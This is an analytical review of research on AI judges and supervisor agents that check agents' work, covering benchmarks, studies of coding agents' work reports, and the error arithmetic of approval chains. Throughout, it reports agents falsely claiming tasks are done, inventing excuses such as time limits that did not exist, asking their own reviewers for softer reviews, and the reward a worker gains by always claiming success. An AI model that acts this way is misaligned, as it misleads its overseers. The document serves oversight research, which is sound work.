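Sun and colleagues had a language model sort the judges' wrong verdicts by type, and people checked the results. In two-thirds of the errors, the judge had accepted an incomplete task, typically because the agent said it was complete. In one such run, the agent was supposed to run a command that lists the changed files in a software project. The command never appears in the terminal, but the judge relied on the agent's account and accepted the run. Judges also wrongly accepted runs in which the agent had acted on the wrong target,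 or in which errors did not show in the final screenshots or the agent's closing remarks.

Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Some of this imbalance arises because the benchmark contains more failures than successes.

Sun and colleagues also write that accepting incomplete tasks was the leading error of every judge, accounting for at least 48% of its errors. This can't be true of all 27 judges, given the recalls they report. About 119 of GPT-5.2's 164 errors were rejections of good runs, so wrong acceptances of every kind made up only 27%. The claim may apply only to the seven judges whose errors they chart. Over all 27 judges, the recalls imply more than four wrong acceptances for each wrong rejection. The typical judge was therefore more lenient than the three-to-one figure suggests, though a few weren't lenient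 at all.

Incomplete tasks may be the most common kind of failure, so the error analysis doesn't show that they are especially hard to recognise. Mistakes in reasoning and planning, which include stopping too early, occurred in 86% of the failed runs. On the hard subset, judges did better on these than on failures in which the agent had misread the screen.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false successes. The main data were 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, in which agents based on eight model families deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In a typical false success, the agent ends by telling the customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". This gave 616 false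 successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A human reader agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

False successes made up 45% of failed runs for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecom company. The telecom share may be lower because the simulated customer can check the result independently, but Advani points out that one such setting isn't enough to establish this. The share of failed runs also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. About 6% of all runs were false successes.

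In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents record in a database whether they succeeded, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent reported success. This figure comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. It excludes runs that stopped without an entry, and two agent designs that reported success every time they finished.

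Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) then assessed about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from tau2-bench. Advani used each judge's verdicts and confidence ratings to calculate its AUROC, the probability that the judge considers a random false success more likely to have failed than a random real success. Across five prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Sonnet reached only 0.63 when the prompt also included the full task specification, with the list of expected actions.

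The judges could hardly tell a false claim of success from a true one, but they were much better at recognising when an agent had admitted failure. In 70% to 82% of comparisons between an honest failure and a false success, they considered the honest one more likely to have failed. Advani counts this as a further error, but both runs failed, so neither order is wrong.

These five judges aren't the best of 2026, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4o did about as badly on OSReward's hard runs, but Opus 4.8 could still identify many of the failures there. AUROC also doesn't measure how many false successes a judge would accept.

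Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54. That result is weak evidence about whether judges approve bad work, because the test contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. A judge that correctly rejected all 200 runs with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words in the record did better than the judges. After training on labelled runs, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks left out of its training, which suggests that the records contain clues the judges missed. However, much of this score could have come from identifying the industry. About 44% of the real successes came from the telecom company, compared with 2% of the false successes, so a classifier using only that difference would reach about 0.71. Classifiers trained on the airline and tested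 on the shop, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

### Whether the agent's account misleads the judge

An obvious explanation for this leniency is that judges believe what the agent writes. Sun and colleagues tested what the verdicts depend on by rerunning twelve judges on OSReward with part of the record missing or changed:

| Change to the record | Verdicts that changed | Average loss of accuracy |
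|---|---|---|
| No reasoning or action text | 22.7% | 7.2 points |
| No reasoning text | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
| Different screenshots, or no marker showing where the agent clicked | 5–7% | Less than 0.5 points |

For comparison, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed when the same judge assessed the same record again with some randomness in its output. The screenshot changes therefore changed no more verdicts than rerunning the judge did. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges accept false successes because they rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

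The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. The action text is real evidence, since it records what the agent clicked, typed and ran. A web agent may have typed a search term thirty steps before the end, and the last few screenshots won't show it. Even a careful judge would change some verdicts if it lost this information.

Because each verdict is either right or wrong, the table also shows how many changes went in each direction. Removing all the text turned about 15 in 100 verdicts from right to wrong and about 8 from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning turned about 7 from right to wrong and about 5 from wrong to right. So the agent's reasoning helps judges slightly more often than it hurts them. If false claims in the reasoning were the main cause of leniency, judges should reject more failed runs without it. It isn't clear whether they did, because Sun and colleagues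 report only accuracy and changed verdicts for this experiment, not the two recalls.

Actions and claims also overlap. Web agents end a run with an action that contains their answer, and the Ubuntu agents have an action called "done", which signals that the whole task succeeded. These claims presumably stayed in the record when the researchers removed the reasoning.

The comparison with the screenshots is also uneven, because Sun and colleagues removed all of the text but never all of the screenshots. They replaced the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first one and the last two, and also tried every length from one to sixteen screenshots. The judges always saw the final screen, which may have contained most of what they needed from the images.

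Andrade and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the agent's account isn't the whole cause. Their judges saw screenshots and a list of actions as the environment had interpreted them, without the agent's reasoning, and were still lenient. (Answers to the user seem to have stayed in. In one case, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the run supported.)

Judges sometimes credit an agent with more than it claims. In a run from *AgentRewardBench*, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the shopping cart, stopped, and told the user it had found the cereal. The judge wrote that the agent had found and purchased it. In an OSReward run, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero although the data it used clearly weren't zero, so the failure was visible on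 the screen.

Advani tested the effect of the agent's closing message by deleting it. The average AUROC over the five judges rose from 0.53 to 0.56, too small a change to mean much with about 200 runs. It rose from 0.58 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.48 to 0.55 for o3-mini, barely changed for Llama, and fell slightly for DeepSeek-R1. If the closing message were the main reason judges accept false successes, the AUROC should have risen well above 0.5. Earlier messages may have contained similar claims, but the judges did no better on average when Advani removed everything the agent had said and left only the customer's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results.

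There is also good evidence that false claims mislead judges. In another *AgentRewardBench* run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. Researchers reported in January 2026 that altered reasoning text alone can mislead judges, and Advani found that altered closing messages can too.

Agents' claims are therefore one cause of leniency, but hiding them from a judge probably wouldn't make it even-handed. In the cereal case, the judge filled a gap in the record with the outcome the user wanted, which fits the idea that judges approve runs when the evidence is unclear. Andrade and colleagues suggest that judge models contain information about what a good run should look like but don't use it while reading a bad one. Their remedy, self-grounded verification, has the judge write down what success requires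 before it reads the run.

### Longer thinking, warnings and votes

More thinking improved the weaker judges and did little for the strongest. On OSReward, turning on thinking raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points, while moving Claude Opus 4.6 from its second-highest thinking level to its highest added 0.4. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because Opus was already thinking a lot. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest.

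Overall accuracy may also not show whether a judge improved at rejecting bad runs or at accepting good ones. Andrade and colleagues found that thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's fail recall from 47% to 55% on web tasks and from 63% to 73% on desktop tasks, with little or no loss of success recall. The model was still much more likely to accept a bad run than to reject a good one.

Warnings and checklists in the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues had already warned all their judges that the action history might contain false claims of success. In one of his prompts, Advani told judges to check five points before answering, including whether the required tool calls had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same AUROC with and without this checklist.

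Majority votes hardly helped, whether they came from one model or several. Andrade and colleagues took the most common of eight verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash on each run, which changed fail recall by only one point. Voting corrects a judge's errors only on runs where most of its verdicts are right. On the failed web runs, individual verdicts were right 48% of the time on average. If the judge accepts a failed run six times out of eight, voting makes it repeat that mistake more consistently.

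Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On OSReward, a majority vote by the three best judges was about one point more accurate than the best single judge. The top judges mostly gave the same verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), and tended to fail on the same hard runs. Kappa was 0.73 for models from the same family and 0.71 for models from different families, so a second judge from another developer would be only slightly more independent than one from the same developer.

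Sun and colleagues note that at least one judge in the pool was right for 99% of the runs, and they see this as room for improvement. This is weak evidence, because a pool with one judge that accepts every run and one that rejects every run would reach 100%. They instead trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, on false successes.

### Judging from a partial record

The main limitation of the OSReward results is that the judges had no tools and, unlike the human annotators, were given only the last five screenshots. If an agent saved a damaged document early in a long run, the judge may not have been able to detect the damage. Some apparent leniency therefore comes from missing evidence, although a cautious judge could reject a run when evidence is missing.

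Judges seem to be more lenient on long runs. Sun and colleagues also compared eight judges with the automatic checks of OSWorld, the desktop benchmark that Andrade and colleagues had used. Acceptances made up 88% of the verdicts that disagreed with the checks. For runs of more than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The researchers attribute this to judges seeing only five screenshots, too few to confirm that a long task is complete. That is plausible, but giving judges up to sixteen screenshots on OSReward brought no steady improvement, so long tasks may also be harder to follow. The automatic checks may also have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

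These error rates don't apply directly to a supervisor with tools, because it could look for the missing evidence. However, the judges with tools in Brown and colleagues' experiment still got about a quarter of their verdicts wrong, even without misleading hints. A supervisor without tools may be in a worse position than the judges on OSReward, which could compare the agent's claims with its actions and several screenshots. The supervisor may receive only the work report, and none of these studies tested judges on the report alone.

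## Observations of agents in real use

A supervisor agent that receives only work reports depends on their accuracy. Benchmarks provide little evidence of that accuracy in ordinary work, because researchers choose the tasks and no developer is waiting for the result. Two studies from 2026 instead examined what coding agents told real developers. There is less evidence on supervisor agents in real use, and it consists mostly of accounts by people who built or used them.

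### How often work reports contain unfaithful claims

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The researchers, a different group from the one that compared answers of equal quality, drew 500 sessions at random and picked one report from each of the 435 that had a suitable one. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and a second checked the annotations.

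A claim counted as *unfaithful* if the record contradicted it or if it asserted more than the record established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

The 37% isn't a rate of failed work, because a task can succeed even if the report miscounts its files, and can fail even if the report is accurate. It therefore doesn't contradict Advani's finding that only about 6% of runs in simulated customer service were false successes.

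A smaller share of individual claims was unfaithful. Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector, their automatic checker, on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Its published error rates imply that about 480 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The unfaithful claims cluster in certain reports, partly because some reports make many more claims than others. If they were scattered at random, nearly three-quarters of the reports would contain at least one. Because of this clustering, a supervisor that finds one unfaithful claim has good reason to check the rest of that report.

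The 37% figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points from random sampling alone, but other limitations matter more. The researchers took one report per session, so a session with thirty reports counts the same as a session with one. *SWE-chat* includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and abandoned sessions may leave no logs, so some of the worst failures could be missing. The researchers didn't count claims that they couldn't settle from the record as unfaithful, which lowers the figure. Nearly all the agents whose model is known used Claude models, so the result is weak evidence about other AI developers' agents. Yang and colleagues describe the 37% as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for the whole collection.

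### A false "Done" after real work

To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers assembled a separate set of disputed claims. In each case, a user had challenged something in a report and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims, some of them in more than one category:

| Kind of claim | Share of disputed claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
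| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the change never reached its destination |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 items on a to-do list that contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A definite cause for silent audio that no test had isolated |
| Evidence from the wrong source or version | 8.3% | A new release called healthy after a check of the old one |

In the first example, the agent's changes belonged in an existing pull request, which is a proposed change that other developers review before it becomes part of a project. The pull request came from a contributor's own copy of the project, so the agent had to send its changes there. It merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed, but it pushed the result to a new branch in the main repository instead and reported "Done."

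The user noticed that the pull request hadn't changed only because it still showed conflicts. When the user asked why, the agent inspected the branches and pushed again under the name it expected, which had no effect. It eventually found it had been using the wrong repository, sent the changes to the contributor's copy, and confirmed that the pull request now contained them.

A judge reading the record of this run would find 225 passing tests and a successful push. A supervisor that reran the tests would see them pass again. To catch the mistake, either would have to open the pull request or compare its source with the destination of the push. A judge could accept the report without any favouritism, or even much carelessness, because the agent had done real work and everything it had checked was fine.

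Many of the other cases follow the same pattern. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. Another agent ran a tool that checks code for errors but kept only the summary line, which showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print the same summary line even when there are errors. Here even the full trajectory would have misled a careful judge, because the agent had filtered out the part of the output that would list errors.

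The 69.3% is a share of the mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted. A user who tries a broken feature will soon find that it doesn't work, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong reason for an earlier bug. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims. After a user noticed a problem, dealing with it took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The means were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

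### What developers object to

The disputed claims came from a larger analysis by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidates, then discarded almost half in a second pass because the conversation didn't support them. Human annotators judged 93% of a sample of the remaining 16,118 episodes to be genuine.

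Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of the developer's explicit instructions (38.33%) and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. The 22.58% is lower than Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, but the two figures measure different things because Tang and colleagues classified objections by what they were about, while Yang and colleagues checked reports for false claims whether or not anyone had objected.

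Comparing the two studies another way gives a rough idea of how often developers let unfaithful reports pass. Tang and colleagues' percentage corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which came from at most 18% of the sessions. Yang and colleagues checked one report per session and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. The studies covered different mixtures of sessions, and the extraction missed some episodes, but the gap suggests that developers often accept an unfaithful report without objecting, perhaps because they don't notice the false claim or it doesn't matter to them.

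Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share doesn't mean that inaccurate self-reporting became more frequent. When they analysed sessions in code editors and on the command line separately, the growth wasn't statistically significant in either group. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes on the command line and 20.36% in editors, and there were more command-line sessions towards the end of the period, which could explain part of the overall increase.

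The study also found that 91.49% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back, but this is weaker evidence than it seems about whether agents correct themselves. The study included an episode only if a developer had objected to something, so an agent that noticed its own false claim and corrected it before anyone complained would not normally appear in the data.

Both studies examine agents' reports to people. They show that a model supervising agents should expect false claims in the reports it receives, but they don't show how it would respond to those claims.

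### A manager agent in a shop

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's offices and another Claude agent managed the first. The shopkeeper, Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers, many of them employees who talked it into bad deals for fun. Claudius had worked alone in the first phase and lost money, partly by giving away discounts and free items. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then added a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

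Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Some of the requests were probably reasonable, and nobody can calculate Cash's success recall or fail recall without knowing which ones.

After Cash arrived as the shop's CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of a sale's revenue, while Anthropic counts refunds and credits as giving up all of it. Cash's rules banned prices with a margin under 50%, which excludes most discounts but doesn't cover refunds, so the generosity may have shifted to forms the rules didn't cover. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite its CEO.

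Anthropic also notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it thinks makes sense because both agents ran on the same model. When an employee offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and proposed terms. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and Cash cancelled the plan.

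The project can't establish that this was self-preference. Anthropic didn't report a comparison with a CEO based on a different model, and another model might also have missed an obscure law about onions. Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 and revised the agents' prompts during the project. It gave Claudius new tools and a constant view of what each item had cost, which could have reduced discounts even without a manager.

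Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions as a friend who wants to be nice would. If so, a model from another developer with similar training might have approved just as many requests. More aggressive prompts later fixed some of Cash's problems, which suggests that instructions mattered too.

Cash's job also differed from that of a supervisor who reads work reports and has to decide whether their claims are true. Cash mostly decided whether proposed favours were wise. One of the project's most useful changes was closer to checking claims. Anthropic had Claudius use its research tools to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and its prices and promises became more realistic.

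Andon Labs has since expanded this arrangement. According to Fortune (2026), it now runs shops and cafés in which a lead agent acts as chief executive over other agents that handle procurement, customers and logistics.

### An evaluator that talked itself into approval

Anthropic had more success with a supervisor in software development. In a March 2026 report, one of its engineers describes a system that builds complete applications over several hours. A planner agent turns a short request into a specification, a generator agent writes the application, and an evaluator agent tests it and decides whether it passes.

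The engineer separated the last two roles because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was obviously mediocre. This tendency was most noticeable in visual design, where no test can prove the agent wrong. It fits the experiments on self-attribution bias, though a separate evaluator also differs from the agent in having its own instructions and not trying to finish the job.

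Separation wasn't enough. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then argued that they weren't important and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The first problem resembles the reversals in Brown and colleagues' experiment, except that no supposed expert had misled this evaluator.

The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he or she disagreed with, and changed the prompt to address them. It took several rounds before the verdicts seemed reasonable. The system also gave the evaluator more to base them on:

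- *The running application.* The evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the application as a user would. It also tested the interfaces between the application's parts and the contents of its database.
- *An agreed definition of "done".* Before each stage of work, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the two agents negotiated until they agreed. One stage had 27 criteria for a level editor alone.
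- *Fixed pass marks.* If the work fell below the threshold on any criterion, the whole stage failed and went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

The pass marks make it harder for the judge to excuse a fault it has found, because strong design can't make up for a feature that doesn't work.

The engineer tested what the system added by giving a single agent and the full system the same one-sentence request for a video game maker. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked about right, but its games didn't respond to any input. The full system produced playable games, but it cost over 20 times as much and left some bugs that the evaluator didn't find.

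This was not all due to the evaluator. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features and divided the work into stages, and the single agent had no such help. The evaluator's findings are better evidence that it was useful. In a later test with Opus 4.6, the system built a music production program. The evaluator described it as a strong application with excellent design, but rejected it because users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, which a judge looking at screenshots could easily have missed.

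This is one engineer's account of a few projects. Verdicts were judged by whether they agreed with the person who had tuned the evaluator, so the report shows that a lenient evaluator can become stricter, but not how many failures it would catch in unfamiliar work. The report still weakens the idea that a supervisor must be a different model from its worker. The evaluator and generator both ran on Claude, as Cash and Claudius did, yet the evaluator became useful once it had specific criteria and a way to test them. The engineer found the evaluator worth its cost mainly on tasks the generator could not do reliably alone.

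### Reviewers that believe the write-up

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes his long runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, with some agents doing the work and others reviewing it. The working agents often skipped the harder parts and then claimed to have finished. Their write-ups listed everything they had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or omitted what was missing.

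Reviewers caught much of this, and often told workers that they were greatly overselling their results. But workers also described missing work as a known limitation or future work, or blamed time limits that didn't exist, and reviewers often accepted these excuses. Greenblatt found workers much more responsive when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing. The reports developers receive may therefore be a poor guide to what a worker tells a supervisor agent.

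Greenblatt gives an example of how a false impression can pass through an intermediate agent. Several agents had worked in parallel on raising a numerical score, and he asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had scored much better by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't clearly point this out, and he wasted time having it refine the combined version. When he asked it about cheating, it told him immediately.

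Agents that had claimed to be finished also usually admitted they weren't when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions. A supervisor could easily ask the same question, but a worker may not answer another agent as frankly, given the excuses it made to reviewers.

Greenblatt improved the reviews by telling reviewers not to trust existing descriptions of the work and by naming the kind of cheating to look for. Neither method was completely reliable. Workers that launched their own reviewers sometimes asked, in their instructions, for a much less critical review. A separate planning agent helped by dividing the work into smaller tasks, checking what each worker had done, and assigning anything missing as a new task.

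Greenblatt allowed a worker to stop only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, but workers sometimes wrote this statement when it was plainly false. The final setup mostly contained the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated, and a very thorough checklist seemed to make Opus 4.6 perform worse overall.

These are one person's impressions, without counts of accepted and rejected reports. Greenblatt says his tasks were unusually hard, often difficult to check, and likely to make such behaviour more common. He expected far less of it in ordinary software work with a developer closely involved, and gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced on tasks like his within a year. His experience is most relevant to supervisors of long autonomous runs with no simple test of success.

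### Systems that check before they accept

Some newer systems don't rely solely on a worker agent's own report. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a project in which a worker translates code and reports a status such as DONE or BLOCKED. If the status is DONE, a separate mechanism checks the work against the task's criteria. The design includes a category for workers that keep reporting completion while ignoring the problems this check finds. It also allows for workers that falsely say they are stuck or that a task is impossible. Checking only reports of success would miss these false reports of failure.

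Two tests suggest how much such checks can catch, although neither observed agents in real use. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared rules for deciding whether an agent had completed its task. Accepting the agent's own report produced 21 false completions in 56 cases, and 37 in 56 when the system had a fault. Checking the state of the system when the agent reported completion reduced these counts to one and zero.

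The timing of a check can matter as much as its accuracy. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while an outside process they couldn't reach restored the fault about once a second. No repair could last, but the agents reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and checks of the outcome rejected all 11. In the ordinary version of the task, the same agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time.

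In each of the 11 runs, the agent based its false report on a real test. It had successfully written test data to the database during the brief interval before the fault returned. A judge that read only the trajectory would have found a real repair followed by a successful test. To learn that the claim was false, the judge would have needed to check the database again a few seconds later.

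## What these error rates imply for a chain of approvals

A supervisor that can't check an outcome itself often has only a judge's approval to rely on. To decide how far to trust that approval, it needs the probability that approved work is good. Success recall and fail recall don't directly measure this, because they give the probability of a verdict when the outcome is already known.

### What one approval is worth

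Suppose 1,000 runs arrive for review and 430 of them are good, the same share as in OSReward, the benchmark of computer-use runs with human verdicts. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the good runs and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones. At those rates it would accept about 392 good runs and 63 failed ones, so 86% of the 455 runs it approved would be good.

The same steps work for any judge. If *p* is the share of good work, the judge correctly accepts *p* × success recall of all the work and wrongly accepts (1 − *p*) × (1 − fail recall). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that approved work is good, meaning the number of good pieces for each bad one:

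$$\text{odds after approval} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{success recall}}{1-\text{fail recall}}$$

The first fraction is the odds that a piece is good before anyone judges it. The second, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely the judge is to approve a good piece than a failed one. For Opus it is 0.911 / 0.111, or about 8.2. An approval therefore raises the odds from 0.75 to 6.2, which is again a probability of 86%.

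The table applies the formula to the recalls Sun and colleagues measured. The last column gives the share of good work among the runs the judge rejected.

| Judge | Runs | Likelihood ratio | Good before approval | Good after approval | Good among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All | 8.2 | 43% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | All | 9.4 | 43% | 88% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | All | 3.1 | 43% | 70% | 3% |
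| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard | 2.3 | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hard | 1.3 | 30% | 36% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 1.1 | 30% | 32% | 19% |

On the hard runs, an approval by GPT-4o tells the supervisor almost nothing, and an approval by Opus leaves it with a coin toss.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o have nearly the same Youden's *J* on the full set, but an approval by GPT-5.2 is much stronger evidence that the work is good. The likelihood ratio depends mostly on how much failed work the judge accepts, which is 8% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for GPT-4o. If Opus accepted every good run, the chance that a run it approves is good would rise only from 86% to 87%. If it halved its false acceptances instead, that chance would rise to about 92%. A supervisor that cares mainly about the quality of what it approves should therefore choose a judge by fail recall, as long as it can tolerate the good work that a strict judge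 rejects.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the judges had no tools and the hard set was deliberately filled with failures. Sampling error alone could move the 86% by about three points in either direction.

The share of good work before approval matters just as much, and it varies from one worker to another. If 90% of the incoming work is good, approval by Opus raises this to 98.7% and approval by GPT-4o to 96.6%. But a reliable worker's remaining failures may be the hardest to see. In Advani's customer-service data, about 82% of the runs succeeded. A supervisor doesn't need a judge to reject runs in which the agent admitted failure, and leaving those out raises the share to 89%. Many of the remaining failures are false successes. If judges handled them as they handled OSReward's hard runs, approval by GPT-4o would raise the 89% only to 90%, and approval by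 Opus to 95%.

Small error rates also add up when a project has many parts. Suppose a project needs ten working parts, and workers get each part right 90% of the time. Without review, the project works 35% of the time. If Opus has approved every part at its full-set rates, the project works 87% of the time. If GPT-4o has approved them, it works 70% of the time. This assumes that the parts fail independently and that the project waits until the judge has approved all ten.

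### A second approver

In a longer hierarchy, a second supervisor may have to approve what the first one passed. If the two make independent errors, the formula applies twice, with the odds after the first approval as the starting point for the second. Two approvals at Opus's rates then raise the share of good work from 43% to 98%. Of the 570 failed runs, 7 get past both supervisors, compared with 63 that get past one. However, the two supervisors together also reject 17% of the good runs.

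Independence here means that the second judge catches the failures the first one missed as often as it catches any others. If the second judge repeats the first one's errors exactly, it approves the same 455 runs, so its approval adds no information and the figure stays at 86%.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both always err on the same items.

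Applying this correlation to two judges with Opus's recalls gives about 93%. The second judge would then reject only 54% of the failures that the first let through, although it rejects 89% of failures in general. The number is rough, because sentence pairs are very different from agent runs and the calculation assumes the same correlation for good and failed work. Still, it suggests that a second approval is useful, but much less so than the multiplication implies.

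The information the second approver receives can matter more than which model it is. If it reads only the first supervisor's message that the migration is complete and approved, it cannot discover a missing test run, so its approval adds nothing. A second approver that reads the record but also sees the first verdict may still defer to it, as judges often deferred to the supposed expert in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

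### Work submitted more than once

A worker whose report is rejected can submit it again. If Opus judges the same failed work three times and each verdict is independent, it has a 0.889³, or about 70%, chance of rejecting all three submissions. Opus therefore approves the failed work about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for a single submission.

Extra attempts help good work less, because the judge already approves 91% of it on the first attempt. Three attempts raise that to 99.9%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8.2 to 3.4, and the share of approved work that is good falls from 86% to 72%. Approval from a strong judge that allows three attempts is therefore about as good a sign of good work as approval from GPT-4o with one. With ten attempts, 69% of the failed work would be approved.

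However, repeated verdicts on unchanged work aren't independent. If Opus's were, two of its verdicts on the same run would disagree about 18% of the time. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on the same records, only 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. A judge tends to repeat its verdict on a particular run, whether that verdict is right or wrong.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, offer a way to estimate the effect of resubmitting work. They had the same judge repeatedly choose the better of two answers and modelled each item as having its own chance of being misjudged. The correlation between a judge's errors on the same item was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. If the correlation is 0.7, their model implies that Opus would approve failed work at least once in three submissions about 16% of the time. If it is 0.95,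 the figure falls to 12%, hardly more than for one submission.

A worker rarely resubmits the same work unchanged, though. If it repairs the fault, the calculation doesn't apply, because the work no longer fails. But a worker that leaves the fault in place and rewrites the report may have learned from the rejection which objection to answer. The second report could then have a better chance of approval than the first, and the true figure could exceed 30%. Greenblatt's reviewers often accepted missing work once workers had described it as a known limitation.

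Resubmission can also happen without anyone planning it. Claude Code's goal command has a Haiku model judge the work after every turn by default, and stops at the first yes. Claude Haiku 4.5's fail recall on OSReward was 87.2%. At that rate, ten independent verdicts on unfinished work would include at least one false yes 75% of the time. The real risk is probably much lower, because successive verdicts aren't independent and work is often plainly unfinished in its early turns. Still, each turn that leaves the work unfinished gives the judge another chance to end the loop by mistake.

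### When the verdicts train the worker

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the judge accepts bad work, training therefore reinforces the behaviour that produced it, so the harm extends beyond that one piece of work. This is why Sun and colleagues single out false successes as the harmful error in a training signal.

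A worker has the most to gain from overclaiming on tasks it usually fails. Suppose it succeeds at a hard task only 5% of the time, and the judge is GPT-4o, with its full-set recalls, and always rejects admitted failures. If the worker admits every failure, it is rewarded for about 5% of its attempts. If it always claims success, GPT-4o also accepts 31% of its failures, so it is rewarded for 34% of its attempts. With Opus as the judge, the figures are 5% and 15%, so a better judge reduces the reward for false claims but doesn't remove it. On an easy task, at which the worker succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-4o would reward 87% of attempts if the worker admitted every failure and 90% if it always claimed success.

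Training also repeats the error many times, since even a modest run needs 51,200 verdicts by Sun and colleagues' count. If 57% of the attempts failed, as in OSReward, Opus would reward about 3,200 failures and GPT-4o about 9,000. The Opus verdicts would cost around $4,000, which gives developers a reason to choose cheaper judges, many of which are more lenient.

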